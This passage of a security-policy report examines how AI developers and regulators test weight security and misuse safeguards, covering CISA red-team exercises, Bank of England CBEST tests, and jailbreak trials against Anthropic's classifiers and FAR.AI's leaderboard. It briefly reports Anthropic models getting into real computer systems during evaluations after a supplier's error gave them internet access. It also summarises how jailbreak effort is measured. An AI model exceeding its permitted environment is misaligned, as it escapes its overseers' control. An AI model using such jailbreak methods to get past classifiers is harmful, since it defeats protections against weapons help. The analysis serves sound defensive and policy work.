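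There is a reasonable case for giving up detailed requirements. A fixed list can force a company to spend money on a control that no longer matters, and RAND's benchmarks are only expert guesses about what will stop an attacker. But an outsider can more easily check whether a company carried out an annual test than whether it is "highly protected" against most attackers. Published test results therefore become more important if a company gives up detailed requirements.

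Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern Anthropic, the power to request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

An external review can be quite limited. METR, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, reviewed one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, on the risk that the company's own models might act against their instructions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They began the work before Anthropic announced its embedded evaluators, and they expect different terms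 in future. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't find security weaknesses that the company doesn't know about.

The roadmap covers what Anthropic still intends to do. Its main security goal, due in July 2027, is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements that would protect the weights and the training process. In October 2026, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to this goal because it is building more of its own. The public version leaves out details that could help attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the trust can read the full version and judge whether the company has met the goal, but the public has to rely on what the company reports.

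Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had achieved one of the roadmap's goals, "world-class internal red-teaming", ahead of schedule. The name is misleading because the work involved an automated system for finding ways past the filters that block help with biological weapons, rather than an attempt to break into the company.

Another project comes closer to testing security: Anthropic built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security rules, mostly to find out how much the rules would slow people down. By October 2026 it had explored what working on isolated networks would require, but it had not focused on physical protections to match. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. The work will show Anthropic how much strong security burdens the defender, but it would take a red team to find out how much harder it makes an attack.

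### What other developers have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that AI developers commonly promise stronger security as their models become more dangerous, so that increasingly sophisticated attackers can't steal the weights. Their policies differ in how they describe those attackers and whether they mention security tests.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework from February 2025 has one of the clearest commitments. For high-risk models, it calls for security red teaming that imitates attackers trying to steal the weights, with outside testers where appropriate. This is the right kind of test, but "where appropriate" lets Microsoft use only its own staff.

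OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, calls for regular checks by third-party auditors. A month earlier, the company had announced that a security firm, SpecterOps, was testing its defences with simulated attacks. Naming the firm lets outsiders look up its experience, but they would also need to know what it was allowed to attack, how long it worked and whether it reached anything important.

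Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, updated in September 2025, ties its recommendations to RAND's security levels, with higher levels for more dangerous capabilities, so readers can easily see which attackers the company has in mind. xAI's Risk Management Framework from August 2025 aims to stop a "motivated non-state actor", while Meta's Frontier AI Framework from February 2025 refers more generally to protection against hacking and theft.

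| Developer | Test promised | Tester named | Attacker class | Result published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside red team and penetration tests, in a non-binding plan (2024) | No | Most non-state attackers; part of OC3 | None in the February 2026 appendix on weight security |
| OpenAI | Third-party audits (2025) | SpecterOps | No RAND class | None in the framework |
| Google DeepMind | No particular test (2025) | No | RAND levels that rise with the model's capabilities | None in the framework |
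| Microsoft | Red teaming aimed at the theft of weights (2025) | No | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | None in the framework |
| Meta | No particular test (2025) | No | No RAND class | None in the framework |
| xAI | No particular test (2025) | No | Motivated non-state attackers | None in the framework |

The empty cells in the last column mean that an outsider can't use these documents to estimate attacker effort for any of the six companies. A reader can compare Google DeepMind's security goals with xAI's, for example, but not how hard their weights are to reach. A company with an empty cell may still have tested its security, since large technology companies routinely employ penetration testers and may have good reasons to keep the findings private.

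### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. With no published test to consult, much of the dispute depended on one undefined word.

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably not protected against corporate espionage teams, which its policy listed among the attackers that ASL-3 should stop. Anthropic runs its Claude models in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered staff to steal the weights, in Habryka's view, those staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

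He thought such a theft was unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He also didn't consider Anthropic's use of the data centres especially reckless, but he objected that the policy promised something the company wasn't doing.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud companies, but he could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later said that the May 2025 revision, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

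Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He thought "insiders" could include people at partner companies with authorised access, and he pointed to a US government definition that seemed to support this. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners. At that stage of AI development, he worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups, and he thought that security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat.

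Habryka found this reading of "insider" unnatural. He estimated that it would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others who had read the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he didn't believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

Karnofsky said that by "sophisticated insiders" he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to the systems that process them. On his reading, a data centre technician without authorised access to the weights was in scope after all. He had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against such technicians too, but stressed that he didn't know all the details and that the judgement wasn't his to make.

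Another commenter defended the cloud companies. Amazon, for example, designs its servers so that its own staff cannot reach customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that attackers with physical access to hardware have a long history of success. He added that Anthropic had published a paper on the extra protections data centres would need, which suggested to him that these protections were not yet in place.

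Habryka was right that the policy was unclear, since even a senior employee was unsure of the reason for its wording. But he didn't show that anyone at a cloud company could get the weights. Anthropic offered assurances that outsiders couldn't check. The NCC Group review is useful evidence about Amazon's design, but it doesn't cover Google, Microsoft, or how Anthropic has set up its own systems.

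A red team exercise could settle much of the factual question. The cloud company would have to agree to it, and might not want to know the result. Testers would start with a data centre technician's access and try to reach a stand-in for the weights. If they succeeded, Anthropic would have to strengthen its defences or openly exclude such technicians. If they failed, the evidence would be weaker, but still more useful than a debate about definitions.

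Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. The February 2026 risk report still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process the weights, without specifying whether they must be Anthropic employees.

### The record on weight theft

The second *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and no developer appears to have confirmed one since. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND mentioned happened after the developers had shared the weights, so they are little evidence of how hard it would have been to break in. Meta had given its model to approved researchers before it spread online in 2023, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

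The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two other incidents that came close to what a thief would want. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, a possible theft of algorithmic insights in RAND's terms. In April 2026, a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, through a contractor's access. They were able to use the model but did not get a copy of it.

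A red team that started with an Anthropic employee's account would not have tested the contractor's access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three other incidents from that year, in which Anthropic's models got into real computer systems during security evaluations after a mistake in an outside supplier's test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security". Nobody stole any weights, but a penetration test of the supplier's environment might have caught the mistake.

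Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model's weights have been stolen. Rivals can also improve their own models through distillation, training them on the answers of a better model. Anthropic believes that Chinese companies have used this method to get within a few months of the leading US models. Distillation requires access to the better model's answers but not its weights, so a rival's sudden progress doesn't prove that anyone broke in.

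Someone who steals a model's weights copies them and leaves the original file in place, so the developer may never notice. Even if it does, it might not have to tell the public. SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or injury, and the state can keep the reports confidential. The EU code asks signatories to report serious breaches, including the theft of weights, to regulators but not to the public.

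The clean record is therefore fairly weak evidence that weights are hard to steal. It probably rules out frequent thefts by criminals who want to sell or publish the weights, because those copies would tend to surface. But an intelligence service would have good reason to keep its copy secret.

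## What have published tests in other sectors found?

Some governments and regulators publish the kind of test results that AI developers keep private. The most detailed accounts come from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which tests American organisations' networks by attacking them and describes some of the exercises without naming the organisation. Like these organisations, a large AI developer has many employees, an office network, cloud accounts, and a few systems that matter far more than the rest.

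### How far CISA's testers got

CISA (2023) and CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) each describe an attack on a critical infrastructure operator that had asked to be tested. CISA (2024) describes a test of a federal agency whose defenders had no warning. In all three exercises, the testers took control of the "domain", the system that sets who can log in to which computers across an organisation's Windows network.

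| | February 2023 report | July 2024 report | November 2024 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Large infrastructure operator with several sites | Large federal agency | Infrastructure operator |
| Length | Three months | Eight months, the last three in the open | About three months |
| Starting access | None | None | None, and no prior knowledge of its technology |
| Reached | The domain, but neither of two target systems | The domain and a partner organisation's network | The domain and some of the most sensitive systems |
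| When defenders noticed | Not during the secret phase | Only when CISA told them, after five months | After CISA warned them about a flaw |
| Main lessons | Watch for unusual activity; keep testing even if security seems mature | Use several layers of defence; keep better logs; get IT and security teams to talk to each other | Protect the network as well as individual machines; support staff; don't play down known risks |

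The operator in the February 2023 report did best. The testers reached three workstations connected to the two target systems but got into neither system. A second login check stopped them at one, and they ran out of time at the other before they could try a plan that CISA considered viable. Strong controls around a few important systems can evidently protect them for a while after attackers have compromised much of the network, which is encouraging for a developer that keeps its weights on such systems.

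CISA gives the length of these exercises but not the number of testers, so it is unclear how much attacker effort they represent. Over three months of full-time work, four testers would put in about 52 person-weeks. Ten would put in about 130, which is all the labour available to an outside group in RAND's OC3 class.

At the federal agency, the testers imitated a state attacker. They completely took over one section of the network. A barrier kept them from moving from there into the main Windows network, but they got into that network separately by deceiving an employee. To get into the first section, they needed only a publicly known flaw that the agency hadn't repaired. As with Eligible Receiver, the exercise shows that an attacker much weaker than a state could have succeeded.

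In the November 2024 exercise, the testers sent deceptive emails to 13 employees. One employee ran the files they sent, but a security product that the testers didn't know about blocked them. The product might not stop an attacker who knew about it and could prepare, or testers who had been given a list of the organisation's security tools. The testers then found a way in that an outsider had apparently left behind after an earlier security test. That test had made the organisation easier to attack, which is a good reason to check that testers remove everything they install.

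### When the defenders noticed

Both organisations in the 2024 reports had signs of an intruder that they didn't act on. Security software at the federal agency had quarantined several of the testers' tools, including the first one, but staff did not always read these alerts as part of their daily routine. System administrators investigated odd activity for weeks without the security team knowing. Once the testers had met their first goals, they imitated cruder attackers to attract attention. According to CISA, the agency still did not appear to be actively investigating them when the secret phase ended.

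The agency also kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, so after five months the records of the first two or three months would have been gone. If a developer kept logs for a similar period and discovered an intruder after five months, it could not find out whether the intruder had copied the weights in the first few weeks.

The defenders in the November 2024 exercise did much better once they knew where to look. The testers reported the flaw they had found immediately because they considered it so serious, and the defenders started searching. CISA reports that the defenders declared an incident a week after taking the affected website offline, and over several weeks limited the testers to four machines. The testers still reached some of the sensitive systems. Eventually the organisers told the defenders to stop blocking the testers and only watch.

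In the same exercise, the defenders noticed unusual logins from an important server, and the organisers then told them that it was part of the test. In a real attack they would have had to shut the server down, interrupting hundreds of systems. An AI developer could face a similar choice if it suspected an intruder on the machines of a training run that cost millions of dollars a day. Testers can find out whether staff would raise the alarm, but probably not whether a manager would stop the run.

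After the secret phase, CISA's testers deliberately set off 13 events that should have provoked a reaction. The summary of the February 2023 report states that the organisation did not detect the testers even then, but CISA's table lists reactions to three of the events, though only three. Someone stopped the testers from collecting data and isolated the machine, antivirus software deleted a file, and four employees reported simulated ransomware.

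The removal of data is the most relevant of the 13 events for a developer. In the February 2023 exercise, the testers sent out a gigabyte of mock sensitive data and nobody reacted. In the November 2024 exercise, the organisation probably blocked the first attempt, but the second succeeded. The defenders cut off the testers' access only hours later. At the federal agency, a bug caused one of the testers' tools to send 8 gigabytes over the network in an afternoon, and the agency's monitoring tools did not flag it.

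These results suggest that algorithmic insights, which usually take up far less than a gigabyte, are hard to protect from theft. They are weaker evidence about model weights. Stealing 2 terabytes of weights would take 250 afternoons at the rate achieved at the federal agency, or a much faster transfer that would be easier to detect.

### One attacker against two organisations

In August 2026, CISA published the results of two exercises it had run at the same time, one at a government services organisation and one at a water utility. Both organisations had asked for the test, according to GRC Report. *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (WaterISAC, 2026) describes the testers' methods as nearly identical. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the testers eventually controlled the domain and the cloud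 systems at both organisations.

The utility's security staff took affected machines off the network within 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). At the government organisation, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones, so nobody responded, and the organisation learned about the break-in from CISA.

The testers got from the outside to full control of the government organisation. The utility stopped their first intrusion, so they continued as if they had already broken in, as GRC Report explains. The rest of that test showed only that someone already inside could take control, and the staff caught some of the later activity too. A real attacker would have had to break in again while the staff were on the alert. It is therefore not quite right to call the results a pass and a fail, as Starks (2026) does in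 *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, or two complete compromises, as Paganini does in his headline.

Test results from two organisations are usually hard to compare because different testers attacked them at different times. CISA avoided most of this problem by having one red team test both organisations with the same methods over the same period. The comparison still covered only two organisations, and the testers could have been luckier at one of them. But if two AI developers agreed to a similar paired exercise, their results would be much easier to compare than separate reports from two testing firms.

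### Thirteen tests of UK financial firms

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests under the CBEST scheme. The testers mostly imitated capable state groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The Bank lists weaknesses that they exploited in five areas:

- systems without the latest repairs or with inconsistent settings, and poorly encrypted data
- weak or badly stored passwords, and accounts with more access than they needed
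- monitoring that missed early signs of an attack or data leaving the network
- too little separation between parts of the network, including between development and live systems
- employees who fell for deception, and help desks that didn't check who was calling

The Bank also counts 469 successful "tactics" across the 13 tests, or about 36 per test. This total is hard to use because one firm could account for a large share of it, and a team that tries more things will record more successes against the same defences. The Bank doesn't state how many firms had each weakness, how often testers reached their goals, or how long they needed. Readers can therefore learn what tends to go wrong at financial firms, but not how hard any of them is to break into.

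The summary also includes the firms' own ratings of their threat intelligence, meaning their research on possible attackers. On average, the firms rated themselves above target in every category. They scored highest for day-to-day intelligence work, which the Bank takes as a sign of "well-established processes for detecting and analysing threat activity". But the summary also lists poor detection among the weaknesses testers exploited. The good scores and the poor detection may belong to different firms, but where a firm's rating and its test result differ, the test result deserves more weight.

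For an AI developer, CISA's format is the better one to follow. It covers how long the test lasted, what the testers reached, when the defenders reacted and which defences worked. A developer could publish all of this, add the number of testers, and leave out CISA's detailed technical steps. It could not copy CISA's anonymity, because there are so few leading developers that readers could probably guess which one a report was about. A joint summary like the Bank's would hide individual companies better, but would omit most of the information about attacker effort.

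### Does repeated testing improve security?

The organisation in the February 2023 report regularly tested its own defences and invested in fixing what the tests found. CISA lists this as a strength and gives some evidence that it worked. The testers made slower progress because they found no easy way in among the more than three million internet addresses they looked at, cracked none of the passwords for the 610 service accounts (accounts that programs use) they tried, and found no useful passwords in shared folders.

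However, a password central to one site's login system had not changed in more than ten years. Either the earlier tests had missed it or nobody had acted on the finding. The organisation's monitoring was also much weaker than its outer defences. This may be because ordinary penetration tests are good at finding repairable flaws but give defenders, who usually know about the test, little practice at noticing an intruder. This is only one organisation, and nobody knows how it would have done without the earlier tests.

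The federal agency's defenders were used to catching the agency's own red teams, which had particular habits. When CISA used different methods, it "sidestepped nearly all detections". A developer that tests itself with the same team every year could therefore see its detection rate rise mainly because its staff are learning to recognise that team.

The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testing companies between CBEST tests, and regulators will ask those that don't to explain why. Changing companies should uncover more weaknesses, but it also makes progress harder to measure, since a different result may only reflect the new team's skill.

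A developer could deal with this by hiring a new team for each exercise and also repeating a fixed list of events every year, like the 13 events that CISA provoked. CISA's lists in its February 2023 and November 2024 reports are almost the same. The organisation in the later report reacted to more of the events, although several of the reactions were automatic and no one seems to have followed them up. Repeating the list would show whether detection of those events had improved, and using a new team would show whether the improvement extended to an unfamiliar attacker. Some events would have to stay secret, or the defenders would prepare for the list.

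Organisations don't always fix weaknesses after they are found. Before the November 2024 exercise, the organisation's security team had warned managers about the outdated software that CISA later found, and the managers had accepted the risk. An outsider taking part in a programme for reporting weaknesses then used the flaw to get in. That persuaded the managers to install a filter, but staff set it up to observe attacks rather than block them, and the flaw was still usable when CISA arrived.

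The federal agency made more progress. It removed over 30% of its Windows service accounts, changed most of the remaining passwords and rebuilt whole groups of servers. CISA reports "measurable improvements in response times" during the three months when testers and defenders worked together. But by then the staff knew about the attack and were discussing it with the testers every week, so another secret exercise would be needed to find out whether they would now detect an intruder without being told.

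In *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, an undated article, American Banker reports that basic security gaps persist even at some of the world's most regulated institutions. This does not show that CBEST has failed, because each annual summary covers a different group of firms, testers improve, and firms keep adding new systems. The Bank collects weaknesses, so it will find some every year even if each one takes longer to find. A better check would compare a firm's first and second tests, with similar starting access and tester effort. CISA and the Bank are much better placed than outsiders to do this because they know which organisations they tested.

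Anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking whether organisations that do well in tests suffer fewer breaches. Even if the firms were named, small samples would make this difficult. If firms with good results suffered a serious breach in 5% of years, and firms with bad results in 10%, a researcher would need about 435 firm-years of data for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With 13 tests of different firms a year and three years of data on each firm, collecting enough would take about 22 years of testing. Six AI developers would produce only 60 firm-years in a decade, so evidence that tests predict breaches will have to come from larger industries.

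### What carries over to AI developers

Most of the weaknesses that CISA and the Bank of England both describe come from everyday routines and human error, so they probably occur at AI companies too.

| Finding | Does it carry over to an AI developer? |
|---|---|
| Alerts that nobody acts on | Very likely, since it depends on staffing and routine |
| Employees who fall for deception | Very likely in any large workforce |
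| Passwords stored where an intruder can find them | Likely, though hardware login keys limit the damage |
| Accounts with too much access | Likely, since many researchers work directly with models |
| Too little separation between systems | Likely, especially between research and the customer service |
| Old or unrepaired systems | Less likely at a young company, but possible at its suppliers |
| Data leaving unnoticed | Likely for small secrets, doubtful for terabytes of weights |

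Deception worked on some employees in both exercises, though the samples were small. Two of seven employees gave the testers access in February 2023, and one of 13 ran the testers' files in November 2024. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who wrote to 40 people would have a 96% chance of fooling at least one, if each person reacted independently. A developer with thousands of employees has to assume that someone will be fooled and that its other defences will have to stop the attacker.

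Old equipment played a large part in CISA's results. The organisation in the November 2024 report had weakened a security setting to keep some ageing systems working, and the testers went unnoticed for months on machines too old for its monitoring software. A company founded in the last ten years has less old equipment, although Google's and Microsoft's AI teams belong to much older companies. But AI developers change their systems quickly and rent much of their computing power, so they may have gaps that are rare at a water utility.

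A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold its model weights. Such a limit may not protect a bank's secrets, which may be small enough to get out anyway. None of these exercises tested whether limiting the transfer rate would prevent the theft of terabytes of data.

The published cases are not a random sample. CISA chose which exercises to write about, and it may prefer those that others can learn from. Its red team took control of the domain at all five organisations in its four reports. If the five had been picked at random, this would suggest with 95% confidence that such a team succeeds at least 55% of the time. Four of the five had also asked for a test. Some organisations ask because they take security seriously and others because they suspect a problem, so volunteers could be better or worse protected than average.

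These exercises could overstate or understate how hard a target is to breach. CISA's testers reported serious flaws as soon as they found them, which gave the defenders in the November 2024 exercise a warning they would not have had from a criminal. The same defenders later had to stand down, which made the testers' work easier. The three months that an operator's sensitive systems held out, and the minutes that a utility's staff needed to react, are therefore poor estimates of the equivalent times at an AI company.

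## What has testing of misuse safeguards shown about attacker effort?

AI developers record how much effort testers spend trying to get past misuse safeguards, which are meant to stop users from getting dangerous help from a model, though they don't publish reports like CISA's about their own networks. Most of these tests look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a subject. Developers worry less about a single harmful answer, because an amateur trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps.

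### Anthropic's classifier trials

Anthropic guards its models with classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of an early version. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

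None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five. They combined usage logs with participants' self-reported hours to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They warn that the self-reports may have made the estimate too high.

The classifiers were strict partly because Anthropic had not yet tried to make them practical. They would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which is far too much for a commercial product.

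For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a version of Claude that blocked questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the company's website, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak (a single method that works on all the questions) and another with a borderline universal one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

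A later trial tested classifiers that use less compute and refuse only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Test | Questions | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks | Lowest average effort compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
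| Invited trial | 10 | 4,720 | 0 | About 1,600 hours |
| Public demonstration | 8 | 3,700 | 1 | About 780 hours |
| Newer classifiers | 8 | 1,700 | 0 | About 570 hours |

The last column assumes that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour of work, and gives the shortest average time per jailbreak that fits the result at 95% confidence. The newer classifiers are much more usable, but the evidence that they are hard to get past is weaker because the test was shorter. Under the same assumption, the first two results could easily differ by luck. If a universal jailbreak took 3,700 hours to find on average, 4,720 hours of work would still produce none 28% of the time.

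These averages are much higher than the time the successful participants needed. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic estimates that the four participants who answered all eight questions in the demonstration each spent at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Together they account for about 5% of the 3,700 hours. An attacker who could hire one of those four would need about 50 hours of work, while one who hired from the whole crowd would pay for about 925 hours per successful person. The 925-hour figure may be too low, because the 339 participants include only people who got past the first question, and others probably tried and failed.

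The difference in hours between skilled and average testers also affects bug bounties. Anthropic set its top reward for a universal jailbreak at $26,000 and calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. The average participant, at 925 hours per success, could expect about $28 an hour, so a reward that attracts the best testers may not attract many others.

### How long the UK's experts needed

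The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards in cooperation with leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. By the time of the report, they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

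The 10 minutes don't include the work of discovering the weakness, because the experts used one already public. Olovsson and colleagues had the same problem with students who downloaded published tools. For the later model, the experts had to develop a new method themselves, so the 40-fold increase is partly a change in what AISI was timing. It is still real progress if an attacker can no longer rely on public methods.

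AISI's skill also changes between tests. Xander Davies, who works on this testing at AISI, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. He says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. A more experienced team should need less time to break the same safeguards, so a rise in attack time could understate how much the safeguards have improved.

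The time needed to get past a model's safeguards also depends on the type of request, so a developer can't give one figure for the whole model. Davies gives the example of a model whose safeguards took about 5 hours to get past for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Times for models from different companies ranged from 30 minutes to 5 hours. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much companies invest in safeguards. In data from a public competition, models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

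### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, estimated the cost of jailbreaks in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,500 attacks against four leading models. They picked 1,000 at random from combinations of known methods, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. The attacks were meant to make the models comply with 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

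To save money, each attack was first tried on eight requests per subject. Attacks that worked on at least half were tried on 24 new requests, and those that again met that threshold were tried on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-made attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
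|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

This comparison is fairer than most because every model faced the same attacks and the same pass mark. The ranking also stayed the same when Timm and colleagues changed the assumptions behind their cost estimates.

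The dollar amounts are less reliable. In its launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI calls cyber Grok's weakest subject, at an average of $24 spent per jailbreak found. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker who tries one attack after another and stops at the first that reliably works would spend $206, or $954 without the cheap first round. At $206, cyber is the most expensive of the four subjects in which they got past Grok's safeguards. FAR.AI also claims that $58 bought an attack that worked in every subject, but the technical report records no universal jailbreak of Grok in biology.

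These prices cover only the fees for using the models, not the attacker's labour or the cost of building FAR.AI's tools, so they are useful for comparing models but not for estimating what a newcomer would spend. Skill also matters. The expert-made attacks succeeded 12 times as often as the random ones against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini.

The $14,000 for Claude and GPT is a lower bound, calculated in the same way as for a run of failed break-ins, so it depends heavily on how much FAR.AI tested. Timm and colleagues give the same figure, $14,200, for Grok's and Gemini's biology safeguards, and a larger test without a success would have raised it. The bound also applies only to attackers who search as FAR.AI did, without adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface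 of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that three Anthropic models, including Fable 5, resisted most automated attacks, and that adaptive search accounted for most of the successful ones.

### Anthropic's automated system and its bug bounty

Anthropic's roadmap goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" required a method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. In February 2026, the company had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, according to its *Previous goals* (2026).

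In October 2026, Anthropic reported how its automated system compared with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Both used the same eight questions and three generations of the classifiers that protect its products, which made 24 pairs of question and classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

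Twenty-three wins and no losses are very unlikely to be luck, even though the pairs aren't independent. But the comparison uses elapsed time, and an automated system may make thousands of attempts at once. Anthropic doesn't give the computing cost, the number of attempts or the scores, so the result can't be converted into attacker effort. It also isn't clear whether the system learned from the bounty submissions, or how often it got complete answers. A system could beat the best human submission and still fall short of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic plans to publish more details. The published comparison leaves out chemical weapons, which were part of the original goal.

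The result weakens safety claims that depend on how much effort people need. The 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak are still good evidence of what 183 people could do with the tools of the time, but they are now little evidence that an attacker with a system like Anthropic's would fail. Successful human attempts remain more reliable evidence because they set an upper limit on the effort needed, which automation can only lower.

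In May 2025, Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would privately find and use a highly effective universal jailbreak, because the attacker would have to find it well before bounty participants and other testers did. A system that outperforms months of bounty submissions in two days could give an attacker that head start.

But Anthropic has the same advantage and can use its system to find and fix weaknesses before a release. An outside attacker would also have to send requests through accounts that Anthropic monitors. Whether automation helps attackers or defenders more will depend on who has the better system and how quickly developers act on what theirs finds. Either way, a developer that reports hours of human testing should also report what its best automated tools achieved.

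### What could carry over to weight security

Misuse safeguards are unusually easy to test. A failed attempt takes little effort and does no damage, so FAR.AI could send several hundred thousand requests. Developers can leave the safeguards unchanged during a test, as Anthropic did with its classifiers in the public demonstration. Testers can also score each answer against a list of details that a harmful answer would contain.

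Even so, the scores contain errors. When people checked 600 responses, Timm and colleagues found their automated graders had missed 24% of successful jailbreaks and counted 2% of failures as successes. In Anthropic's invited trial, the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading.

The attack in the demonstration took 50 hours against safeguards that didn't change, which also makes it look easier than it would be in practice. Anthropic can train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, although deploying it may take days. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of its test data, and the success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

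Developers could use several of these methods in tests of weight security:

- **Effort records.** A developer could publish testers' hours with a margin of error, as Sharma and colleagues did, and check self-reported hours against logs.
- **Partial results.** The report could list how many testers reached each stage on the way to the stand-in for the weights.
- **A common minimum.** FAR.AI's standard is a list of known attacks that some developers already withstand. A similar list for networks would not show that a developer is secure, but failing it would reveal a weakness that others have fixed.
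- **Repeatable parts.** A developer could offer a bounty on a copy of the server that stores its weights, reset the copy after each attempt, and run the same tests on every new version.

Simulated networks already allow repeated tests of complete intrusions. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models recently beat one such network, from AISI. Such replicas can miss problems like one found in Anthropic's invited trial. One report there at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the software around the classifier, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed.

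A developer can't repeat an intrusion into its live network in the same way. Running 1,500 twelve-week exercises one after another would take about 346 years. The testers and the staff would also learn from each exercise.

The defenses also change during a single exercise. Defenders may close an account in week 2, repair a flaw in week 4 and watch more closely from then on, so an hour of work in week 10 is not equivalent to an hour in week 1. Neither a total of 42 person-weeks nor a calculation that assumes a constant chance of success accounts for this. The result can be interpreted only if the developer keeps a dated record of the defenders' actions alongside the testers' hours.

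## How do AI tools change what a test result means?

The result of a penetration test or red team exercise depends on the tools the testers had. AI agents, which are models that can run programs and act on what they find, now do much of the work of breaking into a network. A developer's network that testers failed to break into last year may therefore be easier to break into today, even if it hasn't changed.

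### AI agents and professionals on a live network

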